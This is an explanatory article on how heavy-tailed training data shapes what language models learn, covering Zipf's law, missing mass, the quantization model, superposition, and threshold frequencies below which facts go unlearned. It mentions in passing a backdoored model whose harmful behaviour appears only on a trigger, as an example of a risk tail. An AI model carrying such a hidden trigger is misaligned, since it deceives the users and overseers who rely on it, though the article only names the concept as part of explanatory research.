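# How heavy-tailed data distributions shape rare behaviours and safety failures in language models

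## What is a heavy-tailed distribution, and where does language data have one?

In a heavy-tailed distribution, rare items are so numerous that together they hold a large share of the total probability. Text has this shape. A few words, such as "the" and "of", make up much of any page, while most words in a large dictionary appear once in a long book or not at all. Names, facts and the situations people write about are similarly skewed. Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from trillions of words of text, so they get enormous practice on a few things and very little on most.

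Researchers have linked this imbalance to weak recall of obscure facts and to invented answers. Some also suspect that it causes rare safety failures, in which a model that behaves well thousands of times produces something harmful once. This second link is harder to support, partly because researchers use the word "tail" to mean several different things.

### Zipf's law

The standard description of the skew in language is Zipf's law, after the linguist George Kingsley Zipf, who observed it in the 1930s. To see it, count how often each word occurs in a body of text and sort the words from most to least frequent. A word's place in that list is its rank, r. Its frequency is then roughly

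f(r) = C / r^α

where C is a constant that makes the frequencies add up to 1, and the exponent α is close to 1 for words. With an exponent of exactly 1, the second word is half as frequent as the first, and the hundredth is a hundredth as frequent. Mathematicians call any relation of this form a power law.

Suppose there are a million types (distinct words, facts or whatever one is counting) and the exponent is 1. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000,000 is about 14.39, so C is 1/14.39 and the most frequent type has a probability of 6.9%. The first thousand terms add up to 7.49, so the 1,000 most frequent types account for 7.49/14.39, or about 52%, of the probability. The rarest 900,000 together account for about 16%, although the rarest one has a probability of only 7 in 100 million.

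| Ranks | Number of types | Share of probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 10 | 20% |
| 11–100 | 90 | 16% |
| 101–1,000 | 900 | 16% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 9,000 | 16% |
| 10,001–100,000 | 90,000 | 16% |
| 100,001–1,000,000 | 900,000 | 16% |

Below the top ten, each band has ten times as many types as the one before, but each type is about a tenth as probable, so the bands have about the same total probability. A word drawn at random from a large text is therefore as likely to be very common, like "and", as very rare, like "ephemeral" (Aitchison, Corradi and Latham, 2014, *Zipf's law arises naturally in structured, high-dimensional data*). In 100 flips of a fair coin, by contrast, the number of heads falls between 35 and 65 more than 99% of the time, so all the unusual outcomes together have a probability of less than 1%.

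The few very frequent items are the head of the distribution, and the many infrequent ones are the tail. No natural border separates them, and researchers draw the line in different places.

Zipf's law is an approximation. Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, calls it a "stylized fact", and Berman and Stapleton (2026), in *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers*, note that it fits worst at both ends of the ranking. The top few words are more frequent than the formula predicts, and at the bottom the smooth curve breaks up among words that occur only once. The exponent also varies. *PashtoCorp* (2026), a study of 1.25 billion words of Pashto, fitted an exponent of 1.62, against 1.0 to 1.2 for English, and attributed the difference to the language's many rare inflected forms. But in a pure power law a higher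 exponent means a lighter tail, and at 1.62 the top 1,000 of a million types would hold 99% of the probability. The Pashto collection has 6.3 million distinct word forms, so the fitted slope probably reflects a steep drop at the far end of the ranking, where most of the data points lie, more than it reflects the balance between common and rare words.

A related law, Heaps' law, says that the number of distinct words in a text of t words grows roughly as t^β. Dębowski gives β as about 0.8 for texts the length of a novel, so doubling such a text multiplies its vocabulary by about 1.7. More text keeps bringing in new words, most of them rare, so a larger collection lengthens the tail without exhausting it.

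### Tokens, facts and situations

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The usual way of choosing them, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters, merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token and repeats. Berman and Stapleton found that token frequencies come closer to Zipf's law as the merges continue, so the skew remains when text is split into tokens instead of words. Kim (2025), in *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, found that the 2,500 most frequent words made up 74.4% of one collection of web text and 75.5% of another. In the million-type example above, the 2,500 most frequent types would make up 58% of the text, so the most frequent words account for more of real text than the simple formula implies.

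The best measurements of how often facts appear count mentions of entities, such as people, places and products, in the few training collections that are open to inspection. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, counted mentions of countries in the training text of OLMo-2, a family of open models. China appears 441 million times and Luxembourg 6.8 million, which is still far more than entities in the tail. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, searched 7.4 trillion tokens for people, locations, organisations, works of art and products, and found a long tail in all five groups. According to *LMEnt* (2025), 99.7% of entities in Wikipedia have medium or low frequency.

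Many earlier studies had no access to training text and used stand-ins for frequency, which are least reliable for rare entities, where they matter most. Mozafari and colleagues compared entity mentions with Wikipedia page views and found an average rank correlation of 0.76 (1 would be perfect agreement). Their sample inflates this figure because it combines the 200 most and 200 least mentioned entities of each type. Among the 200 least mentioned, the correlation was 0.10. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't* (2025) reports a rank correlation of only 0.26 between mentions in a large open training collection and counts in Wikidata, a public database of facts.

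Counting how often two entities appear together can overstate how often a text states the fact that links them. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) counts a fact whenever both of its entities occur in one sentence, even if the sentence doesn't state the relation. For instance, any sentence that names "Boeing 747" and "Boeing Commercial Airplanes" counts towards the fact that the second makes the first. Frequency also varies by language. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that most facts in languages with non-Latin scripts occurred very few times or never in an English-centred collection. Researchers have therefore measured the heavy tail of facts, but they usually assume its exact mathematical form. For example, *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that pieces of knowledge follow a power law, by analogy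 with words, and derives its results from that assumption.

Evidence is thinnest for kinds of situation, such as a user asking for medical advice in slang or a program whose tests contradict its instructions. There is no agreed list of situations to count. Each situation combines several features, and the combination can be rare even when every feature is common. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) sorts rarity by language and dialect, culture, specialised field and time, and points out that these categories overlap.

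Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that a model learns discrete skills, and that how often text requires each skill follows a power law. To test this, they took a very small language model, collected 10,000 tokens that it predicted well, and grouped together tokens whose prediction seemed to rely on the same parts of the network. If the hypothesis held, group size should have fallen with rank at a slope of about −1.08. They measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, and called the measurement "quite imprecise". The result is compatible with a power law over skills but is far from establishing one. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) argues for a similar conclusion on the grounds that patterns in language build on simpler patterns, so each level has many more patterns than the one below, and each pattern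 recurs less often. If every level had ten times as many patterns, each a tenth as common, Zipf's law would follow.

The closest data to a direct count of situations come from how people use models. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes Claude, sorted a sample of conversations from November 2025 into more than 3,000 work tasks. The ten most common tasks accounted for 24% of conversations. Their share would have been about 0.3% under an even spread and about 34% under Zipf's law with exponent 1, so use is heavily skewed but less concentrated in the top items than word frequency. Anthropic (2026) reported that the share had fallen to 19% by February 2026, partly because coding work moved from the chat site to its programming interface. These figures describe what people ask of a finished model, which may differ a lot from the situations in its training text.

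### How a model learns from skewed text

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then computes a penalty, called the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that does come next. The loss is about 0.1 if the model gave that token a probability of 90%, and about 4.6 if it gave 1%. The program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the loss slightly, and repeats this across the whole collection of training text.

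What pretraining lowers is an average over all positions in the text, and that is why frequent items dominate it. Grouped by type, the average loss is

L = f₁ℓ₁ + f₂ℓ₂ + f₃ℓ₃ + …

where f is the frequency of a type and ℓ the model's average loss when that type comes next. In the million-type example, cutting the loss on the most frequent type by 0.1 lowers L by about 0.007. Cutting the loss on the rarest type by 10, from hopeless to nearly perfect, lowers it by 0.0000007. Kim's measurements show the imbalance in trained models: the 2,500 most frequent words accounted for nearly 75% of the total loss. When Kim enlarged the set of available tokens from 24,000 to 196,000, average loss on the 20,000 rarest words rose from 11.2 to 13.4, yet the overall loss fell from 3.18 to 3.14. By the measure that pretraining optimises, the model had improved.

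A pretrained model continues text, but it does not reliably answer questions or refuse dangerous requests. Post-training is all the later training that shapes the model's behaviour, including safety training. Much of it is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as several thousand example answers written by people. Developers also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Post-training data also have a head and a tail. Badhe and colleagues observe that preference datasets are small and lean heavily towards common topics.

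### Estimating what a sample has missed

Every training collection, however large, lacks some words, facts and situations. Statisticians use the term "missing mass" for the total probability of everything absent from a sample. A method devised by Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimates it from the singletons, the items that appear exactly once in the sample.

Suppose we draw ten sentences at random from a large collection, each naming one French town. Four name Paris, three name Lyon, and Nancy, Sète and Auch get one each. Three of the ten draws are singletons, so the Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass, which is the probability that the next sentence names a town not yet seen, is 3/10. If we set aside each sentence in turn and check whether its town occurs among the other nine, it does for the Paris and Lyon sentences but not for the three singletons. Three of the ten sentences therefore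 name a town that the other nine don't, which suggests that the next sentence has about a 30% chance of naming a new one.

In general, the estimate is N₁/n, the number of singletons divided by the number of draws. If the draws are independent, its average value exactly equals the average missing mass after n − 1 draws. The estimate is very noisy with only ten draws, and it doesn't identify which towns are missing, however large the sample.

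With a heavy tail, the missing mass shrinks slowly. After a million random draws from the million-type distribution above, the types that have not yet appeared still hold about 15% of the probability. After ten million draws, they hold about 2.6%. The singleton rate, which some papers call the monofact rate, is the share of training examples that are singletons. Theorists have used it to derive a lower bound on how often certain models must invent facts.

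### Four tails that are easy to confuse

Everything so far concerns the tail of the training data, which consists of the many items that each occur rarely. Discussions of safety also involve three other distributions.

One heavy-tailed distribution is the range of outputs a model can give to a single query. Chat systems usually draw each token at random from the model's probabilities, so the same question can get many different answers, some of them very unlikely. *A Model-Driven Lossless Compression Algorithm Resistant to Mismatch* (Hu and Tang, 2026) found in a small test that the probabilities of candidate next tokens followed a power law across the middle ranks. The elicitation probability of a behaviour is the chance that one sampled answer to a given query shows it.

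The distribution of risk across queries describes how elicitation probabilities vary from one query to the next. Suppose a model gives harmful answers once in 100,000 conversations. Every query might carry the same 1 in 100,000 risk, or one query in 100,000 might draw a harmful answer every time while the rest are safe. The average risk is the same in both cases, but only the second has a tail of dangerous queries, and anyone who found such a query could exploit it at will.

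Finally, errors differ in severity. A wrong dose in a prescription can do far more harm than a wrong date in an essay, though each counts as one error. A numerical quantity such as harm is heavy-tailed when extreme values are common enough to make up much of the total. A few disasters could then cause more harm than thousands of minor errors.

A heavy tail in one of these distributions does not by itself imply a heavy tail in another. A model trained on extremely skewed text could decline every question about a rare subject, in which case its risk of inventing facts would have no tail. Perfectly balanced text could still produce a model with a backdoor, an undesired behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input. The risk of that behaviour would be near zero on almost every query and near certainty on a few. The tail of outputs can also change when the data does not,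 because common sampling settings discard the least likely tokens before the model picks one, as Badhe and colleagues note.Esta­blishing whether a skew in training data causes a particular failure therefore takes experiments that alter the data and measure the failure. Chan and colleagues ran one on a harmless error, the early habit of naming whichever country is mentioned more often when asked which is larger. The habit nearly disappeared when they evened out the country mentions.

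## In what order do models learn common and rare things?

Frequent items dominate the average loss, so pretraining should teach a model common things early and rare things late. A theory of that order has to explain why a model's loss falls smoothly, roughly as a power law, as developers add parameters (the adjustable weights) or training text, a pattern called a neural scaling law. It also has to explain why particular abilities, such as multi-step reasoning, seem absent from small models and then appear in larger ones. Michaud and colleagues derive both observations from skewed data in their quantization model.

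### The quantization model

Michaud and colleagues model skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta, as separate units that a network has either learned or not. They assume that the frequencies with which quanta are used follow a power law and that networks learn the most used ones first.

Number the skills from most to least used. The probability that a random token requires skill k is

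p_k = k^−(a+1) / Z

where a is a positive number and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is Zipf's law with exponent a + 1. Suppose that each token requires only one skill, and that learning the skill lowers the loss on its tokens by a fixed amount, Δ. A network that has learned the first n skills still has the higher loss on every token that needs a later one, so its average loss is

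L = L₀ + Δ × (pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + pₙ₊₃ + …)

where L₀ is the floor, the loss that would remain after learning everything. The sum in brackets is the total probability of the unlearned skills. For large n it is close to n^−a / (aZ), so the loss above the floor falls as n^−a.

The number of skills learned depends on the size of the network and the amount of data. If every skill uses the same number of parameters, a network with N parameters can hold a number of skills proportional to N, and the loss above the floor falls as N^−a. Now suppose the network is large enough, but learning a skill takes τ examples. A training set of D examples contains about D × p_k examples of skill k, so the rarest skill learned is skill n, where D × pₙ = τ. Since pₙ is proportional to n^−(a+1), n grows as D^(1/(a+1)), and the loss above the floor falls as D^(−a/(a+1)). The exponent is smaller for data than for parameters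 because each further skill is rarer than the last. With a = 0.5, learning ten times as many skills takes ten times the parameters but about 32 times the data.

A smooth average can hide an abrupt change, as a small example shows. Suppose a = 1, which is unrealistically steep but keeps the arithmetic short, the floor is 0, and learning each skill cuts the loss on its tokens from 3 (a 5% probability on the correct token) to 0. Then about one token in 16,400 needs skill 100.

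| Skills learned | Average loss | Loss on tokens that need skill 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0361 | 3 |
| 99 | 0.0183 | 3 |
| 100 | 0.0181 | 0 |
| 200 | 0.0091 | 0 |

Doubling the number of skills a model has learned halves its average loss. Learning the 100th skill lowers the average loss by only 1%, so someone watching only that average would not notice that the model had gone from failing on the tokens that need the skill to predicting them perfectly. If a skill takes 100 examples to learn, this happens when the training set passes about 1.6 million examples.

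### Looking for discrete skills

To check that networks can learn this way, Michaud and colleagues built a task that required a known set of skills. Each input was a string of 500 control bits and 100 task bits. Only one control bit was on, and its position indicated the subtask. Each subtask had its own fixed set of three task bits, and the network had to predict whether an odd or even number of them were on. This kind of problem is called sparse parity, and learning the three bits for one subtask doesn't help with another. The frequency of the subtasks followed a power law with a = 0.4.

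The loss on each subtask stayed flat for a while and then dropped. The networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency, and the average loss fell as a power law, though the exponents did not exactly match the theory. The exponent for training time was about 0.45 rather than the predicted 0.29, because rare subtasks took less time to learn than expected. A subtask 100 times rarer than another took about 42 times as long to learn, rather than the predicted 100 times. The experiment shows that the mechanism can work, but the researchers had built the discrete skills and the power law into the data.

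Real language models fit the theory less neatly. Michaud and colleagues compared the loss on individual tokens across Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes. On some tokens, the loss dropped at a single size, as the theory predicts. On most, it fell at several sizes, which fits the theory if those tokens need several skills. That explanation is hard to refute because enough small steps can approximate any smooth curve. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns is discrete. They also had only one training run per size, so some of the sharp drops may be noise.

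Their attempt to find skills by grouping tokens has a similar weakness. It gave a slope of −1.24, where the theory predicted −1.08. When they tried the same procedure on the sparse parity network, where the true slope was −1.4, they got about −1.1. An error of 0.3 is large when the question is whether the slope is nearer to −1.1 or −1.4.

### Learning order in real training runs

*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* follows individual tokens during training instead of comparing finished models. In the main experiment, researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens and tracked its loss on each token of a fixed test set. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each token's loss over time and took the midpoint of the drop as its learning time. The drops had similar shapes but came at very different times, and the number of tokens learned at each stage fell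 off as a power law. On average, the model learned rare tokens later than common ones. It also learned tokens later if they could be predicted only from a long stretch of preceding text, and it learned code later than general web text.

The researchers reproduced the rate at which the total loss fell by adding up copies of one standard drop, each placed at a token's measured learning time. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the total loss is by definition the average over its tokens, and fitting an S-shaped curve to almost any decline, even a gradual one, will give a midpoint. It is more informative that the loss on the same token dropped at about the same time in separate runs, and that changing the data changed the curve. In an artificial arithmetic task with equal numbers of problems at every level of difficulty, the loss fell almost in a straight line and showed no clear power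 law. In language training, the researchers gave more weight to samples with many tokens that were due to be learned soon, and the test loss fell 11% faster.

Rare things in language also tend to be difficult, so a model could learn them late for either reason. The two can be separated in games such as Connect Four, where early positions recur in game after game but are the hardest to evaluate, because most of the game is still ahead. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, studied AlphaZero, a program that learns such games by playing against itself. Its board positions follow Zipf's law with an exponent of about 0.8 to 1. AlphaZero had its lowest loss on the frequent positions, even though they were the hardest, so frequency mattered more than difficulty here. The loss rose gradually from common to rare positions, whereas the quantization model predicts a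 sharp step between learned and unlearned ones. Neumann and Gros think this is probably because board positions are not independent skills.

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, add difficulty to the theory. They argue that the time to learn a skill is proportional to κ/p, where p is how often the data require the skill and κ is how hard it is to learn given the skills already in place. Computing x⁸, for example, is much easier for a network that can already square numbers. On 64 parity tasks of equal difficulty, frequency and learning time had a rank correlation of −0.80. They also built pairs of tasks in which the answer to one was an ingredient of the other. When the two were about equally common, the network learned the ingredient first. When the combined task was five times as common, the network usually learned the combined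 task first, apparently without going through the ingredient. A skewed dataset can therefore change both the order in which a network learns skills and which earlier skills it builds on. Nobody has yet tested this version of the theory on natural language.

The broadest evidence on learning order in actual pretraining comes from Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*. They tested saved checkpoints of models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters on 91 small tasks, such as copying, capitalising or translating a word, and recorded when each model first passed a fixed accuracy on each task. The order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 over 45 pairs, which included models trained on quite different text. Models learned copying first, then simple changes to words, then tasks that need knowledge, such as translation. They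 usually learned tasks that chain several operations after the component tasks, though 22 of 76 cases were at least partial exceptions. Agreement between models fell substantially when the researchers defined learning by each model's own best score instead of a fixed accuracy. The researchers did not count how often the training text calls for each task, so the shared order could come from frequency, difficulty or both.

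### From Zipf's law to a limit on learning

The quantization model makes strong assumptions about how networks learn. Dębowski asks how much follows from the data alone. He assumes a Zipf exponent α above 1. This implies Heaps' law, which says that the vocabulary of t tokens grows as t^β, where β = 1/α. The probability that the next item is new, or missing mass, therefore falls as t^−(1−β).

The next step assumes that every new item carries some information that the earlier text does not reveal. Dębowski's illustration is an endless stream of statements about a list of random bits, such as "bit 12 is 1", "bit 3 is 0" and "bit 12 is 1" again. The statements never contradict one another, so a bit is a coin flip at its first mention and certain afterwards. No predictor can do better than chance on first mentions, however large it is. Loss above the floor therefore cannot fall faster than new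 items become rare. (In the full derivation this step goes through Hilberg's hypothesis, a law about how the information in a text grows with its length.)

If the Zipf exponent is a + 1, then 1 − β equals a/(a+1), the exponent for data in the quantization model. However, Dębowski's result only limits the speed of learning and doesn't predict it. Experiments with text compression suggest a β of about 0.8, which allows exponents of up to 0.2 for data and 0.25 for parameters. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) measured 0.095 for data and 0.076 for parameters, well below those limits. Exponents vary widely between studies, though, and some of those for data exceed 0.2, so a heavy tail may be enough to make progress slow, but it does not determine the rate.

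### Do abilities really appear suddenly?

The idea that large models have abilities that smaller ones lack became prominent in 2022, when Wei and colleagues collected examples of what they called emergent abilities. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the apparent jumps in ability might come from how researchers score answers.

Liu, Sun and colleagues gave credit on their 91 tasks only for fully correct answers, so models may appear to learn tasks with longer answers later than they really do. This kind of scoring can also make steady improvement look sudden. If a correct answer is ten tokens long and the chance of getting each token right rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, the chance of a fully correct answer goes from 0.1% to 3% to 35%.

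The objection explains some of the reported jumps but not all of them. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous measures, in the loss on single examples and in the internal workings of models during training. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study of 34 models in which every model with more than one layer abruptly improved at in-context learning after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. The study measured this improvement as a difference in loss, so an all-or-nothing score could not have created the jump. The drops in the sparse parity networks were also drops in loss.

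*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) mentions another argument, independent of scoring, that apparently new abilities reflect a predictable improvement in using examples from the prompt, together with post-training that teaches models to follow instructions. On that view, a model may have had much of the skill before a test could reveal it. An ability that appears suddenly on a test is therefore poor evidence that a rare skill has just crossed its threshold, and a drop in the loss on the tokens that need the skill is better evidence.

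### Smooth scaling without skewed skills

Power-law loss can arise without any power law in the data, which is a more basic challenge to the quantization model. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained a small network to compress and then reconstruct inputs built from up to 10,240 features, using far fewer dimensions than features. They used a setting in the training procedure to control how the network handled the shortage of dimensions.

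In one regime, the network stored the most frequent features without overlap and dropped the rest. The loss was then close to the total frequency of the dropped features, as in the quantization model, and it followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did. In the other regime, the network stored all the features by letting them share neurons, which is called superposition. The loss then came from overlap between features. When many features are stored as directions in an m-dimensional space, their average squared overlap is about 1/m, so doubling the network's width halved the loss. This held for a wide range of frequency distributions, including some that were not power laws, and failed only when the frequencies fell very steeply.

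Liu, Liu and Gore examined four families of open language models and concluded that the models are in the superposition regime. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) is more cautious, because the measurements concern the last part of the network, which turns its internal state into predictions, and a matching exponent there does not show what drives the whole network's loss.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, go further and argue that the data hardly affect the exponents at all. They explain the effect of training time through the softmax, the function that turns a model's internal scores into probabilities. To bring a probability close to 1, training must push the scores further and further apart, and the updates shrink as the probability approaches 1. Liu and Gore calculate that loss then falls as training time to the power −1/3, whatever the frequencies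 in the data. In their account, a skewed distribution makes learning harder at every scale, which raises the loss curve without changing its slope. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) found signs of this process in some attention heads, the parts of a model that select which earlier tokens to use, but not in the final layer. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) cites simpler experiments on random walks, from *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), in which the loss followed a power law although the data had no explicit one.

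The softmax explanation doesn't fit the token records well. If it applied to each token separately, individual losses should also fall as power laws, but *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* found plateaus and drops instead. The exponents could in principle also decide between the theories, because the quantization model requires a smaller exponent for data than for parameters, while Liu and Gore predict about 1/3 for both. However, the published measurements vary too much for this. For the Chinchilla models, the original estimate of the data exponent was 0.28, and a later analysis of the same results gave 0.37. Both are above the 0.2 that Dębowski's limit allows if β is 0.8, so the true β for collections this large may be lower.

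Even analyses of the same models can seem to support both sides. Michaud and colleagues fitted the Pythia models with a parameter exponent of 0.083, while Liu and Gore found them consistent with laws that imply 1/3. Part of the difference arises because Liu and Gore subtract an estimated floor from the loss, which makes the remaining curve steeper. The quantization model predicts a slope of −1.08 for the skill frequencies if the exponent is 0.083 and −1.33 if it is 1/3, and the −1.24 measured in the search for skills is compatible with either. Until someone can observe skill frequencies more directly, the shape of the loss curve will be weak evidence of how heavy the tail of skills is.

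The disadvantage of rare items depends less on how this dispute is resolved. Even in the superposition regime, where the network stored every feature, more frequent features were more likely to get strong representations.

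## Why do frequent examples crowd out rare ones during training?

A rare item adds little to the average loss, but learning it would still lower that loss slightly, so one might expect a long enough training run to reach everything in the end. Scaling laws suggest otherwise. A common form is

L = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of data and the other symbols are constants. Unlimited data removes the last term but leaves A/N^α, which only a larger model can reduce. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, conclude that a small model would miss part of its training distribution however long it trained, while a larger model could learn that part from a finite amount of data. This argument extends a fitted curve far beyond the measurements behind it, and it doesn't identify the missing part. To find that, they turned to networks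 simple enough to analyse mathematically.

### Which features a narrow network keeps

In their model, one network learns several tasks through a shared layer, and the width of the layer is the number of features it can hold. A feature here is a pattern in the input that helps to produce the right answers for a task. Its strength is the amount by which the task's loss falls when the network learns it. Huang and colleagues define

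utility = frequency of the task × strength of the feature

and prove that the best network of a given width keeps the features with the highest utility and drops the rest. The quantization model assumes a similar order based on frequency alone. Here the order follows from minimising the average loss, and strength counts too. A complex task, whose signal is spread over many weak features, is therefore at a disadvantage even if it is fairly common.

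Suppose three tasks make up 70%, 25% and 5% of the training examples, and each has four features with strengths 1, 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16. Their utilities are:

| Strength of feature | Task A (70%) | Task B (25%) | Task C (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.250 | 0.050 |
| 1/4 | 0.175 | 0.063 | 0.013 |
| 1/9 | 0.078 | 0.028 | 0.006 |
| 1/16 | 0.044 | 0.016 | 0.003 |

A network of width 5 keeps three features of task A and two of task B, and learns nothing about task C. C's main feature matters as much to C as A's main feature does to A, but its utility is 0.050, below the 0.063 of the weakest feature the network keeps. A network of width 6 also keeps C's main feature, and the loss on C falls by 70%.

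The narrow network has enough room for all four features of C and would learn them if it trained on C alone. It fails on C because of the mixture of tasks in its training data. If C made up 7% of the examples instead of 5%, with A and B shrinking in proportion, C's main feature would have a utility of 0.070 and displace B's second feature, whose utility would drop to 0.061. In this example, that small change in the data would help task C as much as widening the network.

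Huang and colleagues tested the theory by training networks of different widths on 32 tasks whose frequencies followed a power law. The loss on each task matched the prediction, and training ten times longer did not help the narrow networks. But the sharp cutoff depends on the model's simplifying assumption that the shared layer stores features without overlap. Language models seem to store features in superposition, so they could keep weak versions of many more features, and performance might decline gradually as tasks get rarer instead of dropping sharply at a threshold.

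### Learning and forgetting between appearances

A narrow network does learn something each time a rare task comes up. In the example, a batch with examples of task C strengthens the main feature of C and weakens the second feature of B. The loss on B then rises, and later batches undo the change because they contain five times as many examples of B as of C. Interference occurs when updates from one kind of example overwrite what a model learned from another kind. Huang and colleagues prove that the network can retain a rare feature only if the feature's utility exceeds that of the weakest common feature in the network. Below that point, the network repeatedly learns and forgets the rare feature.

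Extra width also makes the common tasks less disruptive, because they change the weights only while the network still has something to learn about them. In the model, the size of their combined update is at most

2 × √(μδ)

where μ is the highest utility of any common feature and δ is the total utility of the common features that the network has not learned. If extra width cuts δ to a hundredth, this limit falls to a tenth. Whatever the network learned from the last rare example is then more likely to survive until the next one.

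The researchers observed the forgetting by withholding a rare task for a fixed number of steps, such as 1,280, and then supplying all the missed examples in a single batch, which kept the task's overall frequency the same whatever the gap. Narrow networks learned some of the task from each of these batches and forgot nearly all of it before the next, while wide networks retained part of it and built on it. By the end of training, networks of every width knew less about the task when the gaps were longer, but the narrow ones lost far more. Bunching the examples also gives a network fewer updates from the rare task, which may explain some of the harm but can't explain why networks forgot the task between batches.

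### A test in language models

Huang and colleagues then looked for the same effects in language model pretraining. They trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, into which they inserted examples of two invented tasks. Each task treated 100 randomly chosen tokens as numbers. One task was to compare two tokens according to a hidden order, and the other was to add them in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap round as on a clock face. Ordinary text is unlikely to contain either task, so the researchers could closely control how often each appeared. They also kept half of the 10,000 possible examples of each task out of training. A model could not have memorised the answers to these, so it had to work out the hidden structure to get them right.

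The frequencies ranged from 7.8 × 10⁻³ down to 2.4 × 10⁻⁸. The lowest corresponds to one example every ten batches, or about 5,000 examples in a run of 50,000 batches. Larger models learned the tasks at lower frequencies than smaller ones and did better on both training and unseen examples. In modular addition, only the larger models with the more frequent examples showed grokking, a late jump from fitting the training examples to solving new ones. Spacing mattered here too. The loss on the comparison task was higher when the researchers inserted 100 examples every 100 batches than when they inserted one in every batch, although the total number of examples was the same.

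They also measured interference more directly. A gradient gives how fast the loss changes with each weight, so it determines the direction of an update. For neurons involved in the comparison task, the researchers calculated the cosine similarity between the gradient from ordinary text and the direction that would improve the task. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In the model with 1 billion parameters, it was almost exactly 0, with a spread of 0.02, so ordinary text hardly affected what these neurons had learned about the task. In the model with 20 million parameters, it was 0.10, with a spread of 0.09.

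Huang and colleagues attribute the positive average to chance collisions because the similarity swung widely from batch to batch, although the average alone would mean that ordinary text helped the small model with the task. The measurement shows that ordinary text disturbed these neurons far more in the small model, but it doesn't prove that the disturbance caused the failure to learn. It also covers only one task and a selection of neurons in one layer.

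Huang and colleagues present their account of why larger models learn more as a complement to two others, that larger models can represent more and that they use data more efficiently. They did not test larger language models, models trained for unusually long, or more extreme frequencies. They varied only frequency in the OLMo runs, because the complexity of a natural task is hard to define. For a developer who needs one rare skill, the results suggest that adding examples of it may be cheaper than enlarging the model, and that spreading the examples through training is better than bunching them together.

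### Threshold frequency

The same competition is sharper for facts. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a problem of allocating limited capacity. A model can store a limited number of bits of information, and the average loss is lowest when each bit is used where it reduces the loss most.

Consider a set of facts, such as the birth dates of many little-known people, that all occur with the same frequency f. Storing one bit about a fact saves one bit of loss each time the fact comes up, so it lowers the average loss by f. This value is the same for the first fact and the last. Web text, by contrast, has diminishing returns, because a model learns its most useful patterns first. If the loss on web text falls as A/M^α, where M is the model's capacity in bits, then the next bit spent on web text lowers the loss by

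αA / M^(α+1)

Here A includes the share of web text in the mixture. As long as f is below the value of using one more bit of capacity for web text, the best possible model uses all its capacity for web text and stores none of the facts. That value falls as models get larger. Once it drops below f, all further capacity goes to the facts until the model has stored every one. Learning jumps because facts of equal frequency become worth storing at the same point.

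Setting the two values equal gives the threshold frequency, below which a model of a given size fails to learn an item:

f_threshold ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

Gu and colleagues tested this with 320,000 invented biographies, each giving a person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. They mixed the biographies with web text and trained models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. When they kept the mixture fixed, accuracy stayed near zero up to a certain model size and then rose quickly to more than 60%. When they kept the model at 70 million parameters, accuracy was near zero if biographies were 25% of the mixture or less, and began to rise steadily only above 30%. The jump also appeared in the loss, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot explain it. A simple reasoning task, calculating the slope between two points, showed the same pattern.

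Longer training did not help the model learn facts below the threshold. With biographies at 20% of the mixture, the 70-million-parameter model trained on 512 billion tokens and still recalled almost none of the biographies, though each one appeared about 3,000 times. Whether a model learns a fact therefore depends on the fact's share of the data and the size of the model, as well as on how often the fact appears.

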